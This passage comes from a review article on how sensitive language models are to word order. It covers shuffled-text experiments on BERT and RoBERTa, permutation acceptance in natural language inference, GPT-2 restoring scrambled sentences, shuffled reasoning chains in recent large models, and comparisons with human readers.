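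Both strategies work because language is redundant. In *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) measured how informative word order was by the mutual information between a sentence and its scrambled version, or how much one reveals about the other. Where order added little, the models' predictions were more consistent between the two versions. On film reviews, the models almost always kept their answer, however informative the order was. On RTE, consistency fell close to chance for sentences whose order carried much of the information. Two of the rival explanations for the 2019 dialogue results therefore also apply here: the task may not need order, or the words may reveal the order.

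A model fine-tuned on normal sentences may also do worse on shuffled text merely because such text is unfamiliar. Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, avoided this problem by shuffling both the fine-tuning data and the test data, so that BERT had only a bag of words to work with in each. The comparison below also includes a simple classifier that averages one fixed vector per word. MNLI is a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

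| Task | BERT, normal text | BERT, shuffled text | Averaged word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 84.2 | 79.8 | 56.0 |
| QNLI (accuracy) | 90.6 | 86.2 | 72.1 |
| SST-2 (accuracy) | 92.6 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| RTE (accuracy) | 68.4 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| CoLA (correlation × 100) | 50.7 | 14.3 | 0.0 |

Except on CoLA, BERT could reach most of its performance without word order. But the shuffled BERT also beat the averaging classifier by 24 points on MNLI, although both received the same words. BERT could relate particular words in one sentence to words in the other, and it may also have inferred part of the original order.

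Some of the losses were concentrated in sentences whose logic depends on word order. On a separate diagnostic set, shuffling lowered BERT's correlation with the right answers from 0.32 to slightly below zero for double negation. The correlation also fell below zero for statements about time, such as "Mary left before John entered", which BERT had handled poorly even in the original order. Surprisingly, it barely changed in the broad category that includes who did what to whom (0.392 before and 0.391 after). BERT sorted medical transcripts into 40 categories slightly better when the words were shuffled, with an accuracy of 34.3% against 30.1%. Averaged word vectors did better than BERT in either condition.

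The vectors and attention patterns for shuffled sentences differed more from those for the original sentences in later layers. Even in those layers, Hessel and Schofield could use the vectors to match words between the two versions far more often than chance.

If order helps so little on these tasks, forcing a model to attend to it should not improve its answers much. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to distinguish real sentences from copies with two words swapped, which it learned to do with about 95% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on the usual tasks. Its sensitivity score rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2, for instance from 0.18 to 0.35 on QNLI. Ordinary accuracy changed little on average, though they present the effect as an improvement. It rose by about 0.1 points on three tasks and 1 point on RTE, and fell by 0.3 points on film reviews. They measured RTE accuracy on a development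 set of 277 examples, so 1 point is fewer than three examples.

### Permutation acceptance

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) studied natural language inference in more detail in *UnNatural Language Inference*. In this kind of task, of which MNLI is an example, a model predicts whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers made 100 shuffled versions of each test pair, leaving no word of either sentence in its original position. A model "accepts" a permutation if it gives the shuffled pair the original pair's correct label.

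Permutation acceptance is the paper's term for a family of measures based on this count. One is the share of examples for which the model accepts at least one of the 100 permutations. Two others are the average share of permutations it accepts for examples it answered correctly before shuffling, and the same average for those it answered wrongly.

In the best-known result, the large version of RoBERTa classified 90.6% of normal MNLI pairs correctly, and for 98.7% of the examples it gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version. The researchers present this as a sign that the model is insensitive to word order, and even as a way to raise its accuracy by reordering words.

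However, a program that picked one of the three labels at random would score even higher than RoBERTa's 98.7%. Its chance of missing the correct label 100 times in a row is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion billion, so it would score practically 100%. Eleven guesses would be enough to exceed 98.7%. A strict bag-of-words model would give all 100 permutations the same label as the original, so it would label at least one permutation correctly only when it had labelled the original correctly. With RoBERTa's accuracy on the originals, it would score 90.6%. RoBERTa scored higher than that, so word order did change its answers.

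Sinha and colleagues point out that the model was usually confident in the labels it gave to shuffled pairs, so it was not simply guessing. But a model can be confident each time and still switch labels from one shuffle to the next, and such a model would also come close to 100%.

The average acceptance rates are more informative. The table compares the tested models with the two imaginary ones.

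| Model | Accuracy on normal pairs | At least one of 100 accepted | Average accepted, first answer right | Average accepted, first answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bag of words with RoBERTa's accuracy | 90.6% | 90.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Random guesser | 33.3% | about 100% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6% | 98.7% | 70.7% | 38.3% |
| BART-large (Transformer) | 90.2% | 98.9% | 68.9% | 39.3% |
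| DistilBERT (smaller Transformer) | 80.0% | 96.8% | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| InferSent (recurrent) | 65.8% | 90.4% | 84.2% | 35.9% |
| BiLSTM (recurrent) | 66.2% | 92.5% | 80.0% | 35.1% |
| ConvNet (convolutional) | 63.1% | 92.6% | 77.3% | 34.0% |

RoBERTa lies between the bag of words and the guesser. When it had classified the original example correctly, it kept that answer on 70.7% of the shuffles. When it had been wrong, it gave the correct label on 38.3% of the shuffles, not much more often than chance. The second figure leaves out examples for which no shuffle produced the correct label, so the rate for all wrong answers is somewhat lower. A stricter measure counts only examples for which a model labels all 100 shuffles correctly. A bag of words with RoBERTa's accuracy would score 90.6% on this measure. On MNLI and SNLI, the tested models generally scored little more than 10%, though DistilBERT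 and InferSent scored more than 25%.

Several of the older designs behaved more like a bag of words than the large Transformers did. InferSent, a recurrent network, kept 84.2% of its correct answers when the words were shuffled. Gupta and colleagues found that two other recurrent models kept over 75% of their predictions. In the 2019 dialogue experiments, however, recurrent networks reacted more strongly to shuffling than the Transformer did, so neither architecture is consistently more sensitive to word order. A network that reads its input one word at a time can still ignore the order if the words alone are enough for the task.

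The acceptance rate also depended on the dataset. On the first part of ANLI, a dataset considered hard for models of the time, RoBERTa-large was only 45.6% accurate and accepted 39.2% of the permutations of examples it had answered correctly. On a Chinese dataset its acceptance rate was 72.6%, close to the English one, so the effect was not specific to English.

Transformers may accept some shuffled sentences partly because they have learned which parts of speech usually surround each word. "River", for instance, often follows an article. Sinha and colleagues compared each word's neighbours in the shuffled sentences with its typical neighbours in the training data. The Transformers accepted more permutations when the two were more alike, but the other networks did not. The Transformers' answers therefore seem to have depended partly on grammatical patterns among nearby words. The researchers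 suggest that the models were roughly reconstructing the original sentence. If so, the models used knowledge of word order to reach some of the answers they kept.

### How people did on the same task

Sinha and colleagues also gave 200 shuffled pairs to two experts in natural language inference. One chose the correct label for 58% of the pairs and the other for 38%; chance is about 33%. RoBERTa scored 100% on these pairs because the researchers had selected only permutations that it labeled correctly.

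The model's average over all permutations is a fairer figure. On pairs whose originals RoBERTa had answered correctly, it averaged 71% and the better expert scored 65%. On pairs whose originals it had answered wrongly, it averaged 38% and the expert scored 52%. These comparisons are still loose, since permutations that the model accepted may also be easier for people, but they don't show a large advantage for RoBERTa over the better expert. The 20-point gap between the two experts suggests that people can approach the task quite differently, for instance by working out what a sentence probably said or by treating it as nonsense.

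Untrained crowdworkers did worse in the test by Gupta and colleagues, getting 35% of damaged pairs and 77% of normal ones right. The 35% is weak evidence about word order, however, because most of the damaged pairs were not simply shuffled. The nine kinds of damage included deleting half the words, replacing them with random ones and copying one word in place of the whole sentence.

### Classifiers can learn to detect disorder

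A classifier that keeps its answer when the sentence is shuffled may not be making a mistake. Sinha and colleagues argue that a scrambled sentence states nothing that could be true or false, so it cannot imply or contradict anything. But the models had to choose one of three labels, none of which meant "this is not a sentence". Given that restriction, guessing what the writer probably meant is reasonable, and nothing in the training had discouraged it.

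The behaviour became much less common when the researchers trained against it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa again, adding one shuffled version of each normal pair and an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For the shuffled pairs, this term lowered the loss as the entropy of the model's three label probabilities, −Σ p log p, increased. Entropy is largest when each probability is one third, so the term trained the model to be undecided about shuffled pairs. The share of examples with at least one accepted permutation fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal MNLI pairs went from 90.5% to 90.8%.

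The new figure of about one third is what one would expect if the model gave nearly every scrambled pair the same label, which would be correct for about a third of the examples. In that case, it must have recognised the disorder almost without exception. Random guessing would have scored almost 100% on this measure. If the model had missed one shuffled pair in a thousand and accepted such pairs at the old rate of 71%, then with 100 permutations per example, about 7% of the examples would have had an accepted permutation by this route alone, and the total would have risen by 4 or 5 points. But the results on seven test sets all lay between 32.8 and 33.4%.

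Gupta and colleagues reached a similar result by adding an "invalid" label to each task's usual two or three. RoBERTa then identified between 95% and 99.8% of the damaged inputs, and its accuracy on normal text fell by at most 1.9 points. Rejecting answers below a certain confidence worked much worse, because the original model's confidence was nearly as high on nonsense as on sentences.

So a classifier that ignores shuffling can learn to detect it with a little more training. This is strong evidence that these networks had not lost all trace of order, but it does not show that they could use order to work out meaning. A model can recognise a random shuffle from neighbouring words that rarely appear together in normal text, such as "the the" or "of were". A model that used only this local order could still confuse "dog bites man" with "man bites dog", since both contain only ordinary sequences.

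The success of fine-tuning on shuffled sentences fits this account. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large only on shuffled MNLI pairs, then tested it on normal ones. It scored 87.7%, against 90.6% after normal fine-tuning. The model had already read plenty of well-formed text in pretraining, so this result doesn't show whether pretraining itself requires word order.

### Which kind of disorder does the damage

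Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, asked whether the usual shuffles disrupt the kind of structure that matters. They took models trained on normal text and tested them on GLUE tasks altered by about 50 different perturbations, which moved words, pieces of words or single characters. Some perturbations shuffled everything, some shuffled longer chunks, and others only swapped neighbours.

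They measured each perturbation in two ways. The index displacement count measures global disorder as the average distance that characters move, divided by the length of the text. It is 0 for an unchanged text and about 0.5 for one spelled backwards. chrF-2 measures local order by how many pairs of neighbouring characters survive, and it is 1 when they all do.

When "dog bites man" becomes "man bites dog", six of the 13 characters move ten places each, so the displacement is 60/13², or 0.36, most of the way to the maximum. But ten of the twelve pairs of neighbouring characters remain, because all three words are intact. The paper gives an example of the opposite, in which exchanging neighbouring characters turned "The scholar is typesetting." into "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig." Hardly any characters moved far (a displacement of 0.04), but most of the pairs were gone (a chrF-2 of 0.32).

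The damage to the models' scores followed chrF-2 closely and displacement only weakly. For instance, fully shuffling the word pieces hurt RoBERTa about as much as swapping 10% of neighbouring characters. The two changes had a similar chrF-2, although the shuffle moved the text around far more. Ordinary word shuffles cause a lot of global disorder but little local disorder as measured by chrF-2, which helps explain why the models so often keep their answers. A follow-up, *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (2022), extended the perturbations beyond English.

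However, "local" here refers to characters, so much of the finding is that models depend more on recognisable words than on their order. The researchers found the same pattern in networks that read single characters, so the models' fixed vocabulary of word pieces is not the whole explanation. But "cshlori" is not a word to any reader, so breaking up words destroys the bag of words itself.

The evidence on the order of whole words is more mixed. Shuffling runs of three words did less harm than shuffling single words in every task that Pham and colleagues tested, so local word order mattered somewhat. But when Gupta and colleagues shuffled sentences so that no pair of neighbouring words was preserved, at least 79% of the answers still stayed the same, and leftover local word order can't explain those.

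One model in the study by Clouâtre and colleagues behaved much like a bag of words. It had the same architecture as RoBERTa but no pretraining, and learned each GLUE task from that task's data alone. Its scores had very little relation to how far the text had moved. When the researchers set its position vectors to zero in training and testing, its score changed by only about two points in either direction. The pretrained RoBERTa did much better with its position vectors than without them. The researchers suggest that learning to use position takes more data than a single task provides. The 2019 dialogue Transformer also had no pretraining and few training examples.

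### Predicting a masked word instead

Pretrained masked models react very differently on the task they were originally trained for. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) tested mBERT and XLM-R, multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa from about 2019 and 2020, without any fine-tuning. They hid one noun, verb, adjective or adverb in each of roughly 300 sentences per language and counted how often the model's first choice was exactly the missing word.

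They then repeated the test with all the words scrambled, with only the content words scrambled, and with each grammatical head swapped with a word that depends on it, such as a verb with its object. Each cell gives mBERT's accuracy, then XLM-R's.

| Language | Normal order | All words scrambled | Content words scrambled | Heads swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.9% / 30.3% | 1.6% / 0.6% | 12.3% / 16.6% | 6.0% / 7.9% |
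| German | 14.3% / 33.8% | 1.3% / 1.3% | 7.5% / 19.5% | 7.8% / 16.8% |
| Spanish | 25.1% / 33.8% | 1.3% / 1.3% | 14.3% / 17.5% | 6.3% / 10.0% |
| Russian | 27.6% / 29.3% | 0.8% / 1.3% | 11.9% / 14.7% | 6.3% / 7.8% |
| Chinese | 44.3% / 32.5% | 2.3% / 2.5% | 22.3% / 15.0% | 13.3% / 11.0% |

Full scrambling brought accuracy close to zero in every language, even Russian, which marks many grammatical roles by word endings and has a fairly free word order. Allowing five guesses instead of one raised accuracy to at most 6.7%. Even the partial scramble of English, which moved only 16% of the words, made both models lose over 40% of their correct answers.

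The test is severe because shuffling moves the gap along with the other words. In "the scientist ___ the books yesterday", the missing word is a verb. If the scramble puts the gap after "the", most models would predict a noun, but only the original verb would count as correct. Unfamiliar input may also explain part of the fall, as it did for the recurrent dialogue models. But a predictor that used only the bag of words would have made the same guess wherever the gap stood, so its accuracy would not have changed. These models' predictions therefore depended heavily on order.

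The contrast with the classifiers comes largely from the difference between the tasks. A classifier chooses between two or three labels, often on the strength of a few words, while mBERT has to choose the missing word piece from a vocabulary of nearly 120,000. The surrounding words may suggest that the sentence is about science and books, but the model also needs their order to tell whether "analyzed", "laboratory" or "new" fits the gap.

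## Large language models reading and restoring scrambled text

A model may keep its answer on a shuffled sentence because the original order can be worked out from the words alone. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) measured how often this is possible. They gave GPT-2, an autoregressive model from 2019, the words of English sentences in random order and searched for the order it assigned the highest probability.

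### How much of the order the words reveal

Trying every arrangement is impractical, since even 12 different words have 479 million. The researchers borrowed a shortcut from the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Suppose each word's probability depended only on the word before it. Words would then be like cities, and the distance from one to the next would be the negative logarithm of that probability, so the shortest trip would be the likeliest sentence. GPT-2's predictions depend on all the earlier words, so the distances are only estimates based on the current order:

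cost of going from wᵢ to wⱼ = −log p(wⱼ | w₀ w₁ … wᵢ)

The search starts from a random order and repeats three steps:

1. GPT-2 processes the current order, which gives a cost for placing any of the words after any other.
2. The program considers cutting the sentence in three to five places and rearranging the pieces. It ranks these moves by how much they should lower the total cost.
3. Moving a piece changes the context of everything after it, so GPT-2 scores 128 promising candidates as complete sentences. The program keeps the best one if it is more probable than the current order.

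The search stops after 128 rounds without improvement. In one example, it took ten steps to restore a scrambled sentence that included "the housed is 1967, period furniture the exterior beautiful" to the original, which begins "Restored in 1967, the beautiful exterior is complemented by".

The method recovered the exact original for 47 of 250 Wikipedia sentences without punctuation. The sample was hard because it had as many sentences of 40 to 49 words as of 5 to 9 words. For sentences of fewer than 20 words, human judges rated more than half of the results as similar or identical in meaning to the original. The search rarely limited the results, since on a standard set of newspaper sentences, GPT-2 on average gave its own arrangements a slightly higher probability than the originals.

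Some errors changed who did what. For example, a model restored a scrambled sentence about how "Mao Zedong's philosophical essay furthered Marx and Lenin's thesis" as "Marx and Lenin's philosophical essay suggested and furthered Mao Zedong's thesis". Both are good English, and the bag of words gives no reason to prefer the correct one.

Predicting the next word is easier, because the earlier text helps to sort the recent words. Whitammer and colleagues gave GPT-2 50 tokens of context but treated the order of the last few as unknown. They then averaged its predictions over every possible order π of those tokens:

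p(next | C, B) = Σ_π p(π | C, B) · p(next | C, π)

Here C is the earlier text in its normal order and B is the bag of recent tokens. The first factor gives more weight to orders to which GPT-2 assigns higher probability. With seven tokens in the bag, and so 5,040 possible orders, GPT-2's top prediction for the next token was right 36.3% of the time, compared with 38.1% when it had the true order. It ranked the true order first in 83% of cases. When the researchers weighted all orders equally, accuracy fell to 14.3%. A bag-of-words model would have been equally accurate in all three conditions. GPT-2's predictions therefore relied heavily on order, but it could usually infer that order from the words. The test passages came from a re-creation of GPT-2's training data, which may have made the order easier to infer.

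The same method helps explain why classifiers do worse on shuffled text. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on normal sentences and tested it on shuffled ones, then on the same sentences after GPT-2 had sorted the words into a likely order.

| Task | Normal order | Shuffled | Sorted by GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
| QNLI (accuracy) | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 |
| QQP (accuracy) | 87.3 | 72.3 | 84.4 |
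| SST-2 (accuracy) | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| RTE (accuracy) | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| CoLA (correlation × 100) | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 |

On MNLI, sorting the words with GPT-2 recovered 14 of the 18 points lost to shuffling. GPT-2 had no information about the original order, so most of the loss came from the unfamiliar arrangement and not from missing information. The scores for MNLI, QNLI and SST-2 are within a point of those that Hessel and Schofield got by fine-tuning BERT on shuffled text. These two very different methods use only the bag of words and reach similar scores, which may be close to the most that a model like BERT can achieve from the words alone.

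Whitammer and colleagues conclude that word order in English adds surprisingly little information to the words themselves, and they warn against extending this to other languages. Their conclusion is about the text and does not mean that the models ignore order, since GPT-2 could sort the words only because it had learned from ordered text which sequences are likely.

### How people cope with scrambled sentences

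Brain-imaging studies of human readers have the same problem of interpretation. Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, scanned the brains of 47 people as they read 12-word sentences one word at a time. The researchers had scrambled some of the sentences by swapping neighbouring words up to seven times, which produced strings such as "their last on they overwhelmed were day farewell by messages and gifts".

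Other participants rated even a single swap as much less natural, by about two points on a seven-point scale. But the brain's language areas responded as strongly to sentences with seven swaps as to intact ones. The response fell only when the researchers moved related words far apart, as in "larger international tended biggest rises and the to firms companies offer pay". It was then about 40% weaker, close to the response to lists of unrelated words. The researchers concluded that these areas combine nearby words that fit together in meaning, whether or not the order is grammatical.

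Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*, a later study with one of the same authors. They suggest that readers repair a lightly scrambled sentence as they go and then process it normally. In their first experiment, participants uncovered a sentence word by word and could rearrange the words at each step. Participants turned the locally scrambled sentences into fairly grammatical ones, but did much worse with sentences that were written backwards or had related words placed far apart.

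Backward sentences are a good test of whether readers only combine nearby words, because every word keeps its neighbours. If readers did only that, the response in the scanner should have been as strong as for normal sentences, but it was about 67% as strong. Grammatical nonsense, whose words do not belong together in meaning, produced about 97% of the normal response. The repair explanation fits both results better.

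Readers sometimes override word order even when a sentence is grammatical. Many take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. In two experiments in *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* (2025), readers did this more often when a small slip could have produced the odd sentence and when there were other errors around it. Researchers have not settled whether readers misunderstand such sentences at all. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy-Channel Inference* (2025) explains that some think readers get the right meaning at first and go wrong only when they answer a question about the sentence. A language model that gives the plausible answer could likewise have represented the stated order but relied on something else to answer.

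### Why restoring a sentence differs from answering a question about it

If a shuffled news report contains the words "won", "Masters", "Jon" and "Rahm", and no other golfer's name, a model can identify who won the tournament from the bag of words alone. To reconstruct the original report, it must also have learned how English sentences are put together, which a bag-of-words model has not.

Restoration is nevertheless weak evidence of whether a model uses the order of the text it receives. The iterative search with GPT-2 succeeded without using the input's order, because GPT-2 had learned which sentences are likely. A model that relies on probability will also restore the shuffled words of "man bites dog" as "dog bites man", so tests of whether a model can tell who did what to whom need intact sentences.

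The type of scrambling also matters. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to restore 418 scrambled news sentences. They scrambled the letters within each word but kept the words in order, as in "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". The news dated from March to August 2023, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorised it.

GPT-4's restorations reduced the text's edit distance from the original by 95%. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Other models of the time did much worse when the first and last letters of each word were scrambled too. GPT-4 could also answer questions about scrambled passages, keeping 87.8% of the advantage it got from readable passages over passages whose words had been replaced with random letters.

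The experiment shows that GPT-4 could turn bags of letters into words, but not that it could do without word order. The words stayed in their original order throughout, which may have helped GPT-4 work them out. "Wno", for example, could be "won", "now" or "own", but only "won" fits between a golfer's name and a tournament.

### Fixed expressions with one correct order

A shuffled sentence can often be restored in several acceptable ways, which makes restoration hard to score. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with OrderProbe, a test built from 3,543 fixed expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each expression has four characters (syllable blocks in Korean) and one conventional order. Native speakers helped remove expressions whose characters could also form another standard expression.

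The researchers presented each expression in all 23 wrong orders, for a total of 81,489 inputs. The model had to write the correct expression and explain it in one line. Only an exact match counted as a recovery. Putting four different characters in random order would succeed about 4% of the time.

The table gives recovery rates for seven of the 12 models, both when they answered immediately and when they first wrote a line of reasoning.

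| Model | Answer at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 31.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.1% | 62.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 15.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.2% | 24.4% |

People recovered between 46.5 and 88.6% of the expressions, depending on the script. The models averaged 25% for simplified Chinese but only 6% for Korean, barely above chance. A Chinese character usually has its own meaning, whereas a Korean syllable block mainly represents sound and so offers fewer clues.

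The rates are low partly because the models had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-V3.2 recovered three times as many expressions after writing a line of reasoning, so it had much of the necessary knowledge but did not use it in a direct answer. The models tested were available between October 2025 and January 2026, and many were small or already old, so the results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

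Models could often explain an expression that they could not restore. An explanation may need only the four characters, not their order, just as a few telling words may be enough to judge a film review. One expression consists of the characters for "topple", "state", "topple" and "city", and describes a woman of extraordinary beauty. Given a scrambled version, DeepSeek-V3 explained the figurative meaning, while Qwen-3-8B wrote about the destruction of cities and states. Both explanations connect the right words, but only DeepSeek-V3's depends on recognising the expression. When the models reasoned before answering, 11 of the 12 got better at restoring expressions, but most of them scored lower on the accuracy of their explanations.

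Memorization of common expressions explains only part of the recoveries. Models restored frequent expressions more often than rare ones, but still failed on many frequent ones. They did slightly worse on invented expressions with an arbitrarily chosen correct order.

Comparing the 23 scrambled versions gives the most direct evidence on order. The models recovered the text more successfully when the most informative characters stayed near their original neighbours, and much less successfully when those characters were scattered. A model that used only the bag of characters would have done equally well on every version, so the models' output depended on the order of the input, and on local order in particular. Tokenization may partly explain this, because many models have single tokens for common pairs of Chinese characters, and separating a pair changes the tokens.

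### Shuffled reasoning chains

The strongest recent evidence that large models can manage without word order comes from their own reasoning. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (May 2026), Chen, Liao and colleagues collected such chains from three models with between 32 and 671 billion parameters. They shuffled each chain and gave it back to the model that had written it, together with the question and the words "Thus, the answer is", so that the model had to answer immediately and could not solve the problem again.

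The questions came from three tests: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics with whole-number answers), CodeElo (programming problems) and GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science questions). Each cell gives the percentage correct for OLMo-3.1, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.1, in that order.

| What the model received | AIME 2025 | CodeElo | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact chain | 78.0 / 91.3 / 88.7 | 55.9 / 50.3 / 63.5 | 58.1 / 71.2 / 78.8 |
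| Lines shuffled | 78.0 / 90.9 / 89.7 | 46.3 / 43.4 / 61.0 | 55.6 / 71.2 / 78.8 |
| All words shuffled | 77.7 / 62.2 / 89.7 | 0.3 / 31.1 / 27.2 | 48.0 / 55.6 / 69.7 |
| Random words | 0.0 / 3.3 / 2.7 | 14.8 / 21.3 / 20.6 | 22.2 / 38.9 / 47.5 |
| No chain | 0.0 / 4.0 / 0.0 | 7.6 / 21.8 / 0.0 | 35.9 / 44.4 / 47.0 |

On the mathematics problems, OLMo and DeepSeek did as well with a bag of words as with the intact reasoning chain. A version of OLMo that had only been pretrained did equally well, so the ability did not come from later training in reasoning. The researchers suggest that Transformers treat a reasoning chain as a largely unordered set of constraints.

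But the final answer was still in the shuffled chain, so the 62 to 90% on AIME measures how well the models picked out an answer that was already there. In one example the answer, 70, appears seven times in the original chain, and a model can find it without following the argument. When the researchers masked every occurrence of the answer in otherwise intact chains, GPT-OSS fell from 91.3 to 73.3%. It scored 71.3% when they also shuffled the lines, but each line kept its word order, so a line such as "21+49" still showed what to add. They do not report a test with the answer masked and all the words shuffled, which would show how much of the reasoning a model can use from a bag of words.

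GPT-OSS did not simply choose the most frequent candidate. The researchers inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. Accuracy stayed at 91.3% for intact chains and rose from 62.2% to 64.9% for word-shuffled ones. The model could still have compared the candidates with the question and with the other numbers in the chain, which requires little information about word order.

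The random-word control is harder to interpret. Chen, Liao and colleagues say they replaced each word with one drawn according to the chain's own word frequencies. Such a sample would contain most of the chain's common words, usually including the answer if the chain repeated it, so it should have been nearly as useful as the shuffled chain. But accuracy was close to zero, which makes more sense if the words came from many chains pooled together. In that case, the control shows only that the words must come from the right problem.

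Even on AIME, one of the three models, GPT-OSS, needed the word order and lost 29 points when the words were shuffled. On the science questions, shuffling the words removed 29 to 58% of the improvement that the intact chain gave over no chain. The losses were largest in programming, where the answer is a whole program rather than a number to pick out. OLMo solved 0.3% of the programming problems with a word-shuffled chain, fewer than with no chain.

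Shuffling tokens instead of words lowered accuracy on AIME to between 1% and 16%. Token shuffling breaks up words, as do the character-level perturbations of Clouâtre and colleagues, so it also destroys the bag of words.

### Reworded questions and reordered lists

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions from three tests, reworded in ways that should not affect the answers. One version replaced words with synonyms, and the other rearranged the sentences, for instance by turning active sentences into passive ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 points with synonyms and 1.64 points with rearranged sentences.

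The researchers see this as a sign that models depend more on surface wording than on grammar. But some of the synonyms changed the question. In an item on the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct choice "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of any theory. On SQuAD, in which models answer questions about a passage, the two kinds of rewriting did similar harm. Synonyms lowered the score for overlap with the correct answer by 3.38 points, and rearrangement lowered it by 2.72.

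The synonym results don't test word order, because replacing words with synonyms changes the bag of words. Rearranging a sentence is a closer test, but making it passive also adds words such as "was" and "by". A small change in accuracy after rearrangement is consistent with both a bag-of-words model, which would receive almost the same words as before, and a careful reader, who would recognise the same meaning.

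Reordering a list of separate items doesn't change its bag of words, so a bag-of-words model would give the same answer about the list whatever its order. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 models lists of 2,000 items, such as film reviews, and asked which of two labels was more common. Each list had 1,100 items with one label and 900 with the other. The researchers used only items that two of the models had labelled correctly one at a time, and they arranged each list in seven ways.

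The large models did not. Two of them rarely finished within the output limit. For the other 13, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst arrangement ranged from 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 91 for the smaller of two Gemma 4 models. Most arrangements had at most 30 runs per model, so picking the best and worst of seven could produce a gap of about 20 points by chance alone. But accuracy was generally highest when the majority came first, and more than half of the models did worst when it was in the middle. Chance would not produce the same pattern in model after model. The effect persisted with lists of only 100 items and with three alternative prompts.

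As with the recurrent dialogue models, this sensitivity to order is not a sign of better understanding. The researchers examined all 222 reasoning chains in which four of the models reached a wrong answer. In 72% of them, the model mainly went through items from the start of the list, typically stopping within the first 200. When the minority came first, those 200 items all had the wrong label.

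## What a language model loses when earlier text is shuffled

When Haviv and colleagues shuffled everything before a chosen token, a causal model predicted that token much worse. That test disrupts both the order of the last few words, which largely determines what can grammatically come next, and the order of text a paragraph or a page back, so its result doesn't separate the two effects. To continue "the dog that bit the", a model needs those five words in order, but it may only need to know from an earlier paragraph that the text is about dogs. Several studies have therefore left the most recent text intact and shuffled only the text before it.

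### An apparent limit of 50 tokens

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, tested the effect of shuffling earlier text on LSTMs, the standard type of recurrent language model at the time. They trained one on newspaper articles and another on Wikipedia articles. They first measured how much earlier text each model used by cutting off everything beyond a certain distance. Perplexity was within about 1% of normal once the model had the previous 150 tokens for newspaper articles or the previous 250 for Wikipedia articles.

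They then gave the network 300 tokens of context. In the first test, they shuffled a stretch of 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence, at various distances from the word to be predicted. This hurt the network's predictions a lot when the stretch was the most recent one and far less when it was further back. In the second test, they shuffled or reversed everything beyond a given distance. As long as the nearest 50 tokens were intact, the order of the rest had no effect on the loss.

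To test whether the loss was unchanged because the network ignored the distant text, the researchers replaced that text with a random passage of the same length. This raised the loss more than shuffling did, so the network was using the distant words but not their order. They concluded that it retained only the rough topic of text more than 50 tokens back. This is close to a bag of words for the distant text, combined with an ordered memory of the last few sentences.

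The kind of word deleted also mattered. Deleting all the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) more than five tokens back raised perplexity by about 65%, whereas deleting the same number of words at random raised it by 17%. Deleting function words, such as "the" and "of", raised perplexity about as much as random deletion. Beyond 20 tokens, only content words had much influence.

*Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (Subramanian, Collobert and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in autoregressive Transformers. The researchers took sequences of 512 tokens, shuffled the first 256 and measured how well an already trained model predicted the other 256. Predictions just after the shuffled part got worse, but those more than 50 tokens after it barely changed. The paper suggested that the model might not use word order beyond this distance.

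They did not report a test with replaced text, so we can't tell from their result whether the model ignored the order of distant words or the words themselves. Another of their experiments suggests that distant text had limited value in any form. On a collection of books, a 12-layer model that could attend to all 512 tokens had a perplexity of 16.95. When they trained the same design so that each layer could attend only to the last eight tokens, perplexity rose to 20.19. The restricted model could still use some earlier text by passing information from layer to layer, but its 12 layers could reach back only about 100 tokens.

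### Lost information and unfamiliar input

Both studies altered the text only at test time. A model may do worse on such text because the shuffle removed information it needed, or because the input is unlike anything in its training data. Unfamiliar input can greatly reduce performance, as it did for the recurrent dialogue models of 2019.

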